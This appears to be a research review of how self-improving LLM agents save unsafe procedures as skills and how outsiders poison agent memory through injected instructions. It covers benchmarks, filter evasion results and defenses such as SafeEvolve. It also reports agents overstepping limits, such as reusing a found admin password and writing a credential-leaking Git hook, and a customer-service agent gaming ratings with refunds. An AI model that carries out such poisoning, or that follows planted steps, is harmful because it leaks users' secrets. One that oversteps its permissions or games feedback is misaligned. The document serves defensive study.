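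Text from one skill can also change the agent's judgement about another. In a second experiment by Xie and colleagues, agents installed a harmful skill in 1.1% of trials, but in 83.9% when a review skill had first endorsed it. Ordinary software treats such an endorsement as text unless a programmer has made it count as permission. Installing one skill can also make an agent ignore the rules of another. In *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), a model with two skills for writing commit messages followed one in full and ignored the other, including rules that did not conflict. An agent could likewise ignore a safety rule that it had followed in testing.

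Unlike ordinary software, a model can also refuse a request. When Wang and colleagues openly asked agents to download and run an unknown program, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands in all nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Six other models complied most often with no skills installed (17 of 18 trials) and less often with a risky pair installed (11 of 18), so the skills did not cause compliance with that request. Zhou and colleagues found that plain requests led to harm more often when the skills had complementary abilities, but those requests were harmless in themselves, so the two results are compatible.

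If an agent often runs the same chain of skills, the operator can write the order into a script. An integration test can then cover that sequence, which removes much of the difference between what is tested and what runs, but the agent can no longer adapt the sequence.

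## Agents that save their own unsafe practices

An agent can finish a task by breaking a rule, such as by restarting a booking service with an administrator's password that it found in a log. If it saves the steps, every later run that reuses them will use that password too. Checking that the run succeeded would not catch this, because the forbidden step made it succeed.

An agent that saved every successful run would also save many that broke the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Across three models, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. The share of tasks that the models completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24% when runs with violations no longer counted. Some violations were false statements to the customer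 rather than forbidden actions, so not all of them would become steps in a saved skill. A language model also did most of the judging.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a procedure's success is evidence that it is useful, but does not authorize its wider reuse. Most systems that write skills from experience do not separately check whether wider reuse is permitted.

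### Misevolution before skills

Shao and colleagues introduced the word "misevolution" in 2025 for an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in the model's weights, the agent's memory, the tools it builds and the workflow that connects its steps. In one of their memory results, a coding agent refused requests less often after it distilled its own strategies.

In another case, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its actions and the ratings that customers gave. Its behavior was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, although nobody had attacked it or asked it to do harm.

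To test this more widely, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such histories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. With the histories in context, seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without the histories. Telling the models to treat the memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tested nine models on contaminated memories, also found that safety instructions gave limited protection and that correcting the memory worked better.

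The tool experiment most closely resembled a skill library. An agent first built a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar task where the archive might be hostile. Across 25 cases and eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Each sequence was only two tasks long, so the experiment did not test what happens as an agent keeps adding to and revising a library.

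### A leak that an agent saved and repeated

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, follow procedures through such a library. They define skill misevolution as a failure in which an agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill from its own experience and later causes harm by following it. Three things have to happen:

1. **Writing.** The agent, or the software that updates its library, puts the unsafe procedure into a skill.
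2. **Retrieval.** A later task brings that skill into the agent's context.
3. **Execution.** The agent follows the skill and causes harm.

Their main example uses Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. Git can run a small script, called a hook, whenever a certain event occurs. A user asked Claude Code for a hook that sends the local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address each time someone switches to another version of the code. The user also asked the agent to keep this as the team's standard. The agent wrote the hook, and the program AutoSkill turned the run into a skill.

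Many tasks later, a new session included a request for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of the project, with the usual synchronisation of settings. An agent without saved skills wrote a script that copied template files on the same machine. The agent with the library retrieved the skill and wrote a hook that sent the contents of the settings files to an outside address. Both agents completed the task, so they would score equally on a measure of usefulness.

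The library also affected a task unrelated to Git. When asked to package a program with a health check and the standard registration step, the agent without a library wrote nothing. The agent with the library finished the job using another saved skill, but its startup script also collected every environment variable, including any passwords, and put them in the registration message.

Both later requests refer to a standard convention, which gives the agent a reason to look for one in its library. This is realistic, since people do ask for "the usual setup", but it probably also makes retrieval more common than it would be if the requests mentioned no convention.

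### Clearing everything except the library

When an agent misbehaves late in a long series of tasks, the cause could be an old conversation, a leftover file, a running program or a skill. Mao and colleagues built a test environment, SkillMisevo-Gym, to separate these possible causes. Each task starts in a new, isolated software container with a new conversation, and the files, processes and chat history are deleted when the task ends. Only the skill library carries over to the next task. SkillMisevo-Gym records each version of the library and each set of skills retrieved from it.

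SkillMisevo-Bench supplies the tasks, 525 of them in 25 episodes. Each episode has 21 tasks in seven blocks of three:

| Blocks | Tasks | Does the library change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | Malicious requests with a shared harmful goal | Yes |
| 2, 4 and 6 | Related, benign work with similar tools and vocabulary | Yes |
| 7 (the new session) | Benign requests on files or tools not seen before | No |

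Before block 7, the environment exports the skills as SKILL.md files and loads them into a fresh agent. An episode shows skill misevolution if the final library contains an unsafe skill and, on at least one task in the new session, the agent retrieves an unsafe skill and completes a harmful goal, while an agent with the starting library does not complete one on the same task.

Two comparisons support the claim that the skill library causes the harm. In one, agents did the same 21 tasks without updating their skills, and harm in the new session stayed near zero, so the final requests were safe in themselves. In the other, the researchers kept the skill updates but replaced the malicious blocks with benign ones. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% of tasks to 1.5%, while the share of benign tasks completed hardly changed (52.9% and 50.1%). Since learned skills alone caused little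 harm here, the harm came from what the malicious runs had put into them.

Here the saved skill is unsafe and the later request is harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite case and found that harmless skills, even ones improved only on benign feedback, made agents more likely to act on harmful requests.

### Three patterns of failure

The episodes test three ways a skill can lose the distinction between an unsafe run and an ordinary one. An automated attack-finding agent proposed candidate patterns by trying pairs of malicious and benign tasks. The researchers kept a pattern only if the malicious task succeeded, the benign task was safe without the skill, and the skill was either unsafe or made the benign task harmful. The pattern also had to hold up when they repeated the runs and tried to refute it.

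In 8 episodes, the malicious run uses a familiar label, such as "monitoring" or "setup", for a procedure that does more than the label implies. The agent then saves the unsafe steps as a skill to use whenever a task matches that label. For example, if a "health check" for the booking service also sent out the server's passwords, the agent would retrieve the same steps when asked for a health check on the payments service.

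*A lost limit on a dual-use procedure (8 episodes).* Automation that routinely copies files to the company's backup server becomes unsafe if it can also send them to an unverified address. The skill keeps the general template for copying files but drops the restriction on what the agent may copy and where it may send it.

*Spillover from a chain (9 episodes).* In a malicious run, the agent collects data, processes it and sends it out, then saves all three steps as one procedure. When someone later asks for a local summary of the server's logs, which needs only the first two steps, the agent also sends the data out. This resembles the chain of gathering, compressing and posting files, except that here one skill contains every step.

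A reviewer might miss the problem in any of these cases. A model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps looked, from 1 (blatant) to 5 (fully disguised), and the skills from most methods averaged between 3 and just over 4. At a score of 4, only a reviewer concerned with security would object.

### What agents wrote and what they reused

Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five published methods for learning skills, and also tested Hermes with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved one in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. Learning skills raised the completion of benign tasks in 15 combinations and of malicious tasks in 17. A developer who chose a method by its benign results alone would not see the increase in completed malicious tasks.

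The results differed by agent. Every method raised the completion rate for malicious tasks on Hermes and OpenClaw, four of five did on Claude Code, and only two of five did on Codex. Codex had the least room to get worse, because it already completed 65.3% of the malicious tasks without learning any skills, compared with 43.6% for Hermes. Some of the increases were very small. On Claude Code, one method raised the rate from 56.0% to 56.4%, which is one extra task in 225.

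Harm in the new session depended heavily on the learning method. These are the rates for two of the agents, as judged by Grok-4.5, a model that had no part in building the benchmark:

| Method | Learns from | Claude Code: unsafe retrieval | Claude Code: harm | OpenClaw: unsafe retrieval | OpenClaw: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EvoSkill | Failed runs | 53.3% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
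| AutoSkill | All runs | 49.3% | 18.7% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| SkillsVote | Successful runs | 42.7% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| SkillOpt | Scored runs | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SkillClaw | All runs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% |

SkillsVote led to harm four times as often on Claude Code as on OpenClaw, although both ran the same model. SkillClaw had low harm rates but produced little useful learning. By the same judge's count, Claude Code completed 28.0% of the benign tasks in the new session with SkillClaw, compared with 26.7% with no learning and 65.3% with AutoSkill. With SkillOpt, it completed 45.3% and harm occurred in one task out of 75, so useful learning doesn't always bring much harm.

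A single episode shows how the path can differ when the method stays the same. Each agent here used AutoSkill in the episode with the Git hook, and each completed all three tasks in the new session:

| Agent | Skills written | Unsafe skills | Tasks with unsafe retrieval | Tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12 | 7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codex | 12 | 7 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Hermes | 8 | 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
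| OpenClaw | 13 | 10 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Hermes retrieved an unsafe skill every time but caused harm only once, so reading an unsafe skill does not always lead an agent to follow it. Codex caused harm without any recorded retrieval of an unsafe skill. A similar gap appeared when Codex used EvoSkill: it retrieved a skill rated unsafe in 13.3% of new-session tasks but caused harm in at least 25.3%. Either the judge failed to flag some unsafe skills, or skills that look acceptable on their own led to harm. The library is still the likely cause, since nothing else carried over to the new sessions. However, a monitor that watches only for the retrieval of flagged skills would miss about half of these cases.

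The harm ratings seem sound. Three people labelled 450 runs without knowing which method had produced them. The main judge, Gemini-3-Flash, agreed with their majority label on 93.3% of the runs, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

### What counts as success

EvoSkill raised the malicious completion rate the most on every agent, to between 70.7% and 83.6%. This is partly because it learns only from failures, and in this experiment a malicious run counted as a failure if the agent did not achieve the harmful goal. So when the agent refused, EvoSkill treated the refusal as a defect and wrote or edited a skill to correct it.

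Mao and colleagues counted a completed harmful goal as a success. SkillsVote learns only from successes, so it could learn from these runs. SkillOpt changes its single instruction document only if the change raises the score on replayed tasks, and harmful completions raised that score too. This scoring matches a deployment in which the system takes its feedback from whoever made the request, since a person who asks for a leak will approve of getting it. A company that scored runs by whether they followed its own rules could expect better results from these three methods.

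But the problem doesn't depend on that choice. AutoSkill uses no score and still carried harm into the new session on every agent. Hermes's built-in method also needs no sign of success. After a run, a second turn of the model reviews the conversation in the background and chooses what to save. In one episode it wrote six skills, five of them unsafe, although the agent doing the work had made no request to save anything. In the new session, the agent retrieved unsafe skills for all three tasks. It did what the user asked each time, but all three tasks ended in harm.

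### How much bad experience it takes

Nine malicious requests out of 21 is far more than most agents will meet. Someone who could submit tasks but could not see or edit the library would have to supply all nine. (Outsiders can also plant such experience in material that an agent reads.) The researchers therefore stopped two combinations early, Claude Code with AutoSkill and Hermes with its own method, and ran the new session on the library as it then stood:

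| Malicious tasks so far | Harm in the new session | Benign tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 56.7% |
| 9 | 41.3% | 56.7% |

Most of the increase came with the first three tasks. However, the starting figure of 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where agents without learned skills caused almost no harm. Claude Code with AutoSkill also caused harm in 34.7% of new-session tasks after nine malicious tasks in this experiment, compared with 16.0% in the main one. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Nobody has tested whether one malicious request among hundreds of ordinary ones would be enough to produce the effect.

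When the malicious blocks came first, 40.7% of the benign learning tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.8% when they came last, because more tasks followed the unsafe update. Benign runs did not offset malicious ones when both were mixed in the same update; harm rates changed by less than 2.5 points on average. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library through all later revisions. These results fit that description, at least over 18 learning tasks.

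One model, MiniMax-M2.7, ran all four agents and wrote the skills, so the differences between agents come from the software around the model. Other models might behave differently. Without any learned skills, MiniMax-M2.7 completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks, and a model that refused more of them would have fewer unsafe successes to save. In a related experiment with GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues stored completed runs of harmful tasks in the model's memory, and successful attacks rose throughout the experiment, although the later requests were also harmful.

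### How SafeEvolve works

Mao and colleagues also propose SafeEvolve, a safeguard that wraps around an existing learning method. It acts when the method writes a skill and again when an agent reuses one.

1. **A critic reads the new skill.** This language model also sees the skill's lineage, a record of its origin, revisions, earlier audits and results in use. It returns a risk score ρ between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
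2. **A deleter edits it.** A model removes the marked passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything. It has at most two attempts.
3. **SafeEvolve accepts or rejects the edit.** The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
4. **Retrieval takes risk into account.** SafeEvolve ranks skills by estimated utility minus risk, u − ρ. A Git hook skill with a utility of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5 scores 0.4, so it ranks below a less useful skill with a utility of 0.6 and a risk of 0.1.
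5. **Bad results count against a skill.** After a harmful run, SafeEvolve adds one to the harm count of every skill that the agent had retrieved. It retires a skill after two harmful uses or once its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills of little use and keeps at most 32 active.

Allowing only deletions stops the repairing model from inventing new behaviour, but it also prevents SafeEvolve from adding a missing safeguard, such as a request for approval in a deletion skill. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes an unrelated method with the same name that instead writes new safety skills from an agent's failures and recoveries.

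Deleting a step can break a useful skill. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP (for "utility-preserving") therefore instructs the deleter to keep the skill's structure and its benign steps. It then replays the repaired skill on a small set of benign tasks and estimates the change in usefulness, ΔU = U(repaired) − U(original). If the repaired skill fails the replay or ΔU falls below a set threshold, SafeEvolve-UP discards the repair and quarantines the original, which can return later. Skills that later cause harm are ranked lower, then quarantined and finally retired.

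### What SafeEvolve prevents and what it costs

The researchers tested both versions on OpenClaw only, averaging the results for AutoSkill and EvoSkill. They compared them with two existing security products for OpenClaw and with a control that managed the library in the same way but looked only at usefulness. The last three columns refer to the new session:

| Safeguard | Unsafe share of skills | Unsafe retrieval | Harm | Benign tasks completed |
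|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 26.1% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 22.5% | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.4% | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 19.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut unsafe retrieval by about three-quarters and harm by about four-fifths. Agents using it completed almost as many benign tasks during learning (58.0%, versus 58.4% without it), but 12.7 percentage points fewer in the new session. SafeEvolve-UP reduced this gap to 1.3 points with little loss of safety.

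In the new session, agents using SafeEvolve, SecureClaw and SafeEvolve-UP did harm in six, seven and eight of 150 tasks respectively. These differences are too small to rank the three. SecureClaw, which checks an OpenClaw installation against security rules and tightens its settings, also left the agents more useful than either version of SafeEvolve did. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is in the library. With SecureClaw, agents still retrieved an unsafe skill in a quarter of the tasks, and those skills could do harm if somebody copied them to an agent without the same protection.

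The averages also combine very different results for EvoSkill and AutoSkill. Managing the library for usefulness alone eliminated new-session harm with EvoSkill (28.0% to 0.0%) but did not reduce it with AutoSkill (14.7% to 16.0%). SafeEvolve lowered harm with both, to 1.3% with EvoSkill and 6.7% with AutoSkill. AutoSkill's unsafe skills were often useful, so a safeguard there seems to need some direct evidence about safety.

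SafeEvolve did not make the agents much better at refusing malicious requests. They completed 66.0% of them with SafeEvolve and 70.4% without it. SafeEvolve limits how much an unsafe run affects later runs, but preventing the unsafe run requires other safeguards, such as a check on each tool call.

Mao and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without the deleter, harm in the new session rose from 4.0% to 7.3%. Without retirement for unsafe skills, harm rose only to 5.3%, but unsafe retrieval doubled to 17.3%, and the agents completed 60.7% of the benign tasks instead of 40.7%. Retirement therefore seems to account for most of the lost usefulness, because it removes whole skills, including their safe steps.

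Retirement also works only if something recognises a run as harmful. The experiment used a judge for this. In the Git example, the user asked for the standard hooks and received hooks that worked, so they would have had no reason to report the leak.

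## Injected instructions that become skills

Suppose the agent is deploying the booking service and gets an error it has not seen before. It searches for the message and finds a page with a solution. The outsider who owns the page has added a step to otherwise correct advice, telling readers to send a diagnostic file to an address the outsider controls. The agent follows the page, the error disappears, and the agent saves the steps as a skill. Three weeks later it uses the skill to release the payments service and sends that service's diagnostic file to the same address.

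Here the user is honest and the harm comes from text that the agent read while doing ordinary work, whereas in the experiments on skill misevolution the harmful procedure came from a user's request. In memory poisoning, an outsider causes an agent to write harmful content into its long-term memory. This often begins as a prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the agent reads. A prompt injection works only while that material is in the agent's context, but memory poisoning needs just one successful write and can keep working after the outsider removes the original material.

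According to Dash and colleagues, the outsider needs the agent to write to memory, include the planted instruction in what it writes, and retrieve it during a later task. The outsider controls none of these steps directly.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which agents write to long-term memory, according to what starts the write and what decides its content:

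| Route | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself |
| Standing policy | Any new material, which the agent compares with a general rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement of what is relevant |
| Summarizing | The conversation reaches a size limit, or the session ends | The model's summary |
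| Experience into procedure | The agent notices that it has found a new workflow, recovered from an error or completed a task | The model's judgement of which steps are reusable |

The troubleshooting page uses the last route, which leads to procedural memory and so has the most direct effect on action. Dash and colleagues also point to two weaknesses in Hermes: it saves new skills without any inspection, and when it revises a skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated. Sending the diagnostic file never causes an error, so each release would make that step look better tested.

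### Testing the write and the later effect

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks. In each test, the researchers plant an instruction in a document, email or other material that an agent uses for an ordinary task. They then search the agent's memory for the instruction or a paraphrase of it. If they find either, they make a related request in a new session and check whether the agent's response reflects the instruction.

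Averaged over OpenClaw and Hermes, the agents stored the planted instruction in 50.46% of tests (the attack success rate). In 41.05% of the cases where they had stored it, it influenced the later session (the retrieval success rate). The averages hide a large difference between the two agents:

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
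| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command with a delayed trigger | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Content that survives summarizing | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Step that becomes part of a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

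As tested, OpenClaw did not turn experience into skills. On Hermes, a planted step had about a 36% chance (58.3% × 61.7%) of entering a skill and then affecting a later session. The same calculation for every type of attack averages about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

Hermes is more exposed than OpenClaw because it saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. An operator could make Hermes safer by restricting what it saves and loads, but it would then lose some useful information.

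The results partly support the view that procedures have the most direct effect. Of the last three attacks in the table, which contain no visible command, the planted skill step most often changed later behavior once the agent had stored it. But the command with a delayed trigger succeeded from start to finish in about 70% of tests on Hermes, roughly twice as often as the skill step.

All these figures come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web tasks, the agent received the planted text directly, in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of fetching it with a tool. The rates in a real deployment could be higher or lower.

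### Why prompt-injection filters leave gaps

A filter that stops prompt injections might seem to stop memory poisoning too, since both arrive in the same material. Dash and colleagues tried four such filters:

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless material flagged | Detected, visible signs of an attack | Detected, no visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
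| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

These filters look for text meant to give the agent orders. The planted step in the troubleshooting guide looks like the steps around it, and sending a diagnostic file to a supplier can be legitimate. To recognize the problem, a filter would need information about where this company allows its agent to send files.

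Retraining the filters on memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose to 47.7%, and it became almost equally good at detecting both kinds of attack, but it also flagged more harmless material (5.3%). Adapting PromptArmor lowered its detection rate to 61.6%.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked personal assistants through emails and calendar invitations and found a similar gap. When prompted to look for injections, GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of the messages that gave the assistant orders but only 6% of those that described false facts or made polite requests.

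### Earlier attacks on stored experience

Researchers who first studied memory poisoning assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) added harmful examples to the memories or knowledge bases of agents for driving, question answering and health records. The agents retrieved these examples when a user's request contained a trigger phrase. With fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, the agents retrieved the harmful examples 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time.

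*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no write access to the agent's memory. The attacker sends queries as any user would, and the agent stores the false reasoning it produces in response. A medical agent could then look up the wrong patient's prescription for a later user. MINJA placed harmful records in memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8% of attacks. It works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory.

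In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted fake records of past successes, which an agent is likely to imitate. Ten of the 110 records in their test memory were harmful. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were harmful. Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent followed the records it retrieved. The attack works only if the agent runs code it finds in documents and the attacker knows which documents it will read.

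### When a poisoned record becomes a skill

In those attacks, the harm depends on the agent retrieving a poisoned record. An agent that learns skills can turn that record into a skill, which it stores separately and uses without retrieving the record again. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how this conversion affects a safety check. They gave two skill-learning systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, 65 poisoned trajectories containing harmful actions such as sending out data or transferring money without permission. A language model judged the trajectories and then the skills made from them.

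With SkillX, the judge flagged 98.5% of the trajectories but only 11.4% of the 264 resulting skills. SkillX made about four skills from each trajectory, so these percentages are not directly comparable. If only one of the four contained the harmful action, even a perfect judge would flag only about a quarter of the skills. Anything2Skill provides a fairer comparison because it made about one skill from each trajectory it used. When Anything2Skill read the trajectories as documents, the judge flagged all of them and 44.4% of the skills. Some of the unflagged skills may be harmless because the conversion dropped the harmful action, so comparing the SkillX percentages probably overstates how much the conversion hides.

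The names and descriptions that the learning system writes cause part of the effect. In a sample of SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content and 10.0% when it also saw their names and documentation. A reviewer could therefore judge a skill's content before reading what the skill is supposed to do.

Ying and colleagues also deleted the poisoned trajectories to see whether the attack would stop. Before the deletion, the system selected a skill that violated the safety policy on 10 of 25 tasks. Afterwards it did so on 8, which is the source of the reported 80% persistence. The deletion did not change the skill library, so the small drop may simply reflect variation between runs. An operator who discovers the false troubleshooting page and deletes the session in which the agent read it would still have the skill. (Withdrawing skills derived from a bad record requires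 version control.)

The attack succeeded on 56.2% of 32 tasks with SkillX and 89.2% of 65 tasks with Anything2Skill. A test counted as a success if, at the routing step, the system selected a skill that an automatic check flagged as a violation. No agent acted on a live service, so these rates don't measure live compromise. The tests used DeepSeek-v4-flash for every step, and 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library were poisoned, a far higher share than an outsider could normally achieve. In a small additional test, a model given poisoned skills wrote code containing dangerous calls for three of four tasks.

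Other learning systems may be harder to poison. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested SkillJack on two of them in *SkillPoison*. The complete harmful behavior reached the skill in three of nine attempts on Trace2Skill and none of nine on AutoSkill. SkillJack did better in some of their later tests, which measured wrong answers on language and coding tasks, so its success seems to depend on both the learning system and the task.

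### Correct experiences, generalized too far

The SkillPoison attack uses only runs in which the agent acted correctly. Suppose an outsider can influence which past runs an agent learns from, and selects several in which it correctly deleted test records without a backup. The agent may then write a skill that recommends deleting any records without a backup. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of the runs, because the fault is in the skill, which doesn't say that it applies only to test records.

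In the experiments, the attacker chose 15 successful runs and could attach notes to them, but could not change what the agent had done. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (HANS), decide whether two sentences mean the same (PAWS), and write data-analysis code (DS1000):

| Learning system | Task | Accuracy, without → with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | HANS | 94.0% → 24.0% | 73.7% |
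| AutoSkill | PAWS | 80.0% → 57.6% | 17.9% |
| AutoSkill | DS1000 | 53.6% → 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Trace2Skill | HANS | 92.0% → 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Trace2Skill | PAWS | 78.6% → 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Trace2Skill | DS1000 | 53.6% → 36.0% | 36.6% |

The paper's headline success rate of 95.71% is the highest of these six results. The attack succeeded less often with fewer runs, such as 34% of the time with five runs on HANS with Trace2Skill.

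The attacker's notes, which attributed each success to the chosen behavior, were essential to some of these results. On HANS with AutoSkill, accuracy returned to 96% when the researchers removed the notes, and also when they kept the notes but stopped arranging the examples across different kinds of task. Correct runs alone therefore did little damage in that test. The harm consisted of wrong answers, and nobody has tested whether the same method would make an agent delete customer records.

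### Agents that copy planted code

An agent can also pick up harmful code from skills it consults while writing a new one. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed eight harmful skills in a library with 232 ordinary ones. A coding agent had to write a reusable tool for each of 153 software tasks, with the five most similar skills as reference material. The agent could copy code from the planted skills, though it could not call them by name.

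Six models copied the planted pattern into new skills on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, which added between 31 and 64 harmful skills to the library. In almost every case the copied code ran and contacted a test server inside the sandbox. The attackers had surrounded the harmful code with other code designed to encourage copying, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks when the surrounding code was absent.

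The experiment made copying more likely than it would be in many deployments, because the agent had to write a new skill every time and the researchers chose tasks that suited the planted tools. When they used all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%.

Once the agent has stored its own harmful skills, later tasks can retrieve and copy those too. Wu and colleagues describe this spread in the way that epidemiologists describe an infection. The average number of new harmful skills that each existing one produces per round is

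ρ = c × q × φ

where c is the chance that the agent copies the code after retrieving the skill, q is how often tasks retrieve the skill in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that remain in the library. If c = 0.5, q = 4 and φ = 0.6, then ρ = 1.2 and the harmful skills multiply. If tasks retrieve each skill only once per round, ρ falls to 0.3 and they die out.

To test this, the researchers removed the planted skills after the first round and ran five more, replacing half of the library each time. Harmful copying persisted in three of the six models. It reached 68% of tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which wrote general-purpose skills and kept retrieving them for unrelated tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied more readily at first, but its skills were so specific that it rarely retrieved them for later tasks, and the copying died out. The formula had predicted that the copying would spread in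 this model, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Blocking the planted skills by name caught none of the agent's copies, because the agent had renamed them. A code scanner found 85% of the copies, but only 7% after a small change to the harmful code, and it also flagged 19% of the agent's clean skills. A system prompt instruction not to reproduce such material worked better, lowering the copying rate to at most 6.7% without a significant loss in completed tasks. Wu and colleagues also propose keeping new skills out of retrieval until a curator has signed them. Screening skills published in a marketplace would not be enough, because the agent writes its copies after that check.

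### One planted result over many sessions

The memory system also affects how long a planted instruction lasts. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. They added a harmful instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. In a second version of the attack, a language model improved the planted text using feedback from trial runs.

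These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences that stayed within one area of work:

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | The same, with improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
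| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but retrieved it much less often than A-MEM. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the instruction. A test that checked only what was in memory would miss this difference.

Monitoring only the first session would also miss much of the harm. With Graphiti and the improved text, the agent carried out the instruction immediately in 4.3% of runs, but in at least one later session in 30.1%. An agent can ignore a planted instruction when it first reads it, save it in its record of the session, and follow it later.

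The effect was much weaker when memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered all four areas. The agent then acted on the instruction in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Mixing the areas accounts for part of this drop. But an agent with Memora still acted on the instruction at least once in 45.2% of runs, because each run included many opportunities to do so.

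### How an outsider's step becomes the agent's own

When an agent reads a troubleshooting page, it can see that the advice comes from an unfamiliar website. When it saves the advice as a skill, it rewrites the step in its own words, under a name it chose, with a note that the procedure worked but no sign of where the step came from. The next agent to load the skill has no reason to treat that step differently from the rest, so it follows the outsider's instruction as if it had learned it from its own experience.

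The same thing happens when an agent copies planted code under a new name, or when SkillX gives a poisoned procedure a harmless description. MemoryDojo shows that it can happen repeatedly. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one version the system had written or altered after the first session. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

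Rewriting also stops some attacks. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, did not store the instruction in 39% of runs. Anything2Skill made no skill from 38 of the 65 poisoned trajectories it read as documents. When Zhang and colleagues tried two earlier attacks on two learning systems, the systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts. But the attacks that get through are harder to recognize after rewriting than they were in the original material.

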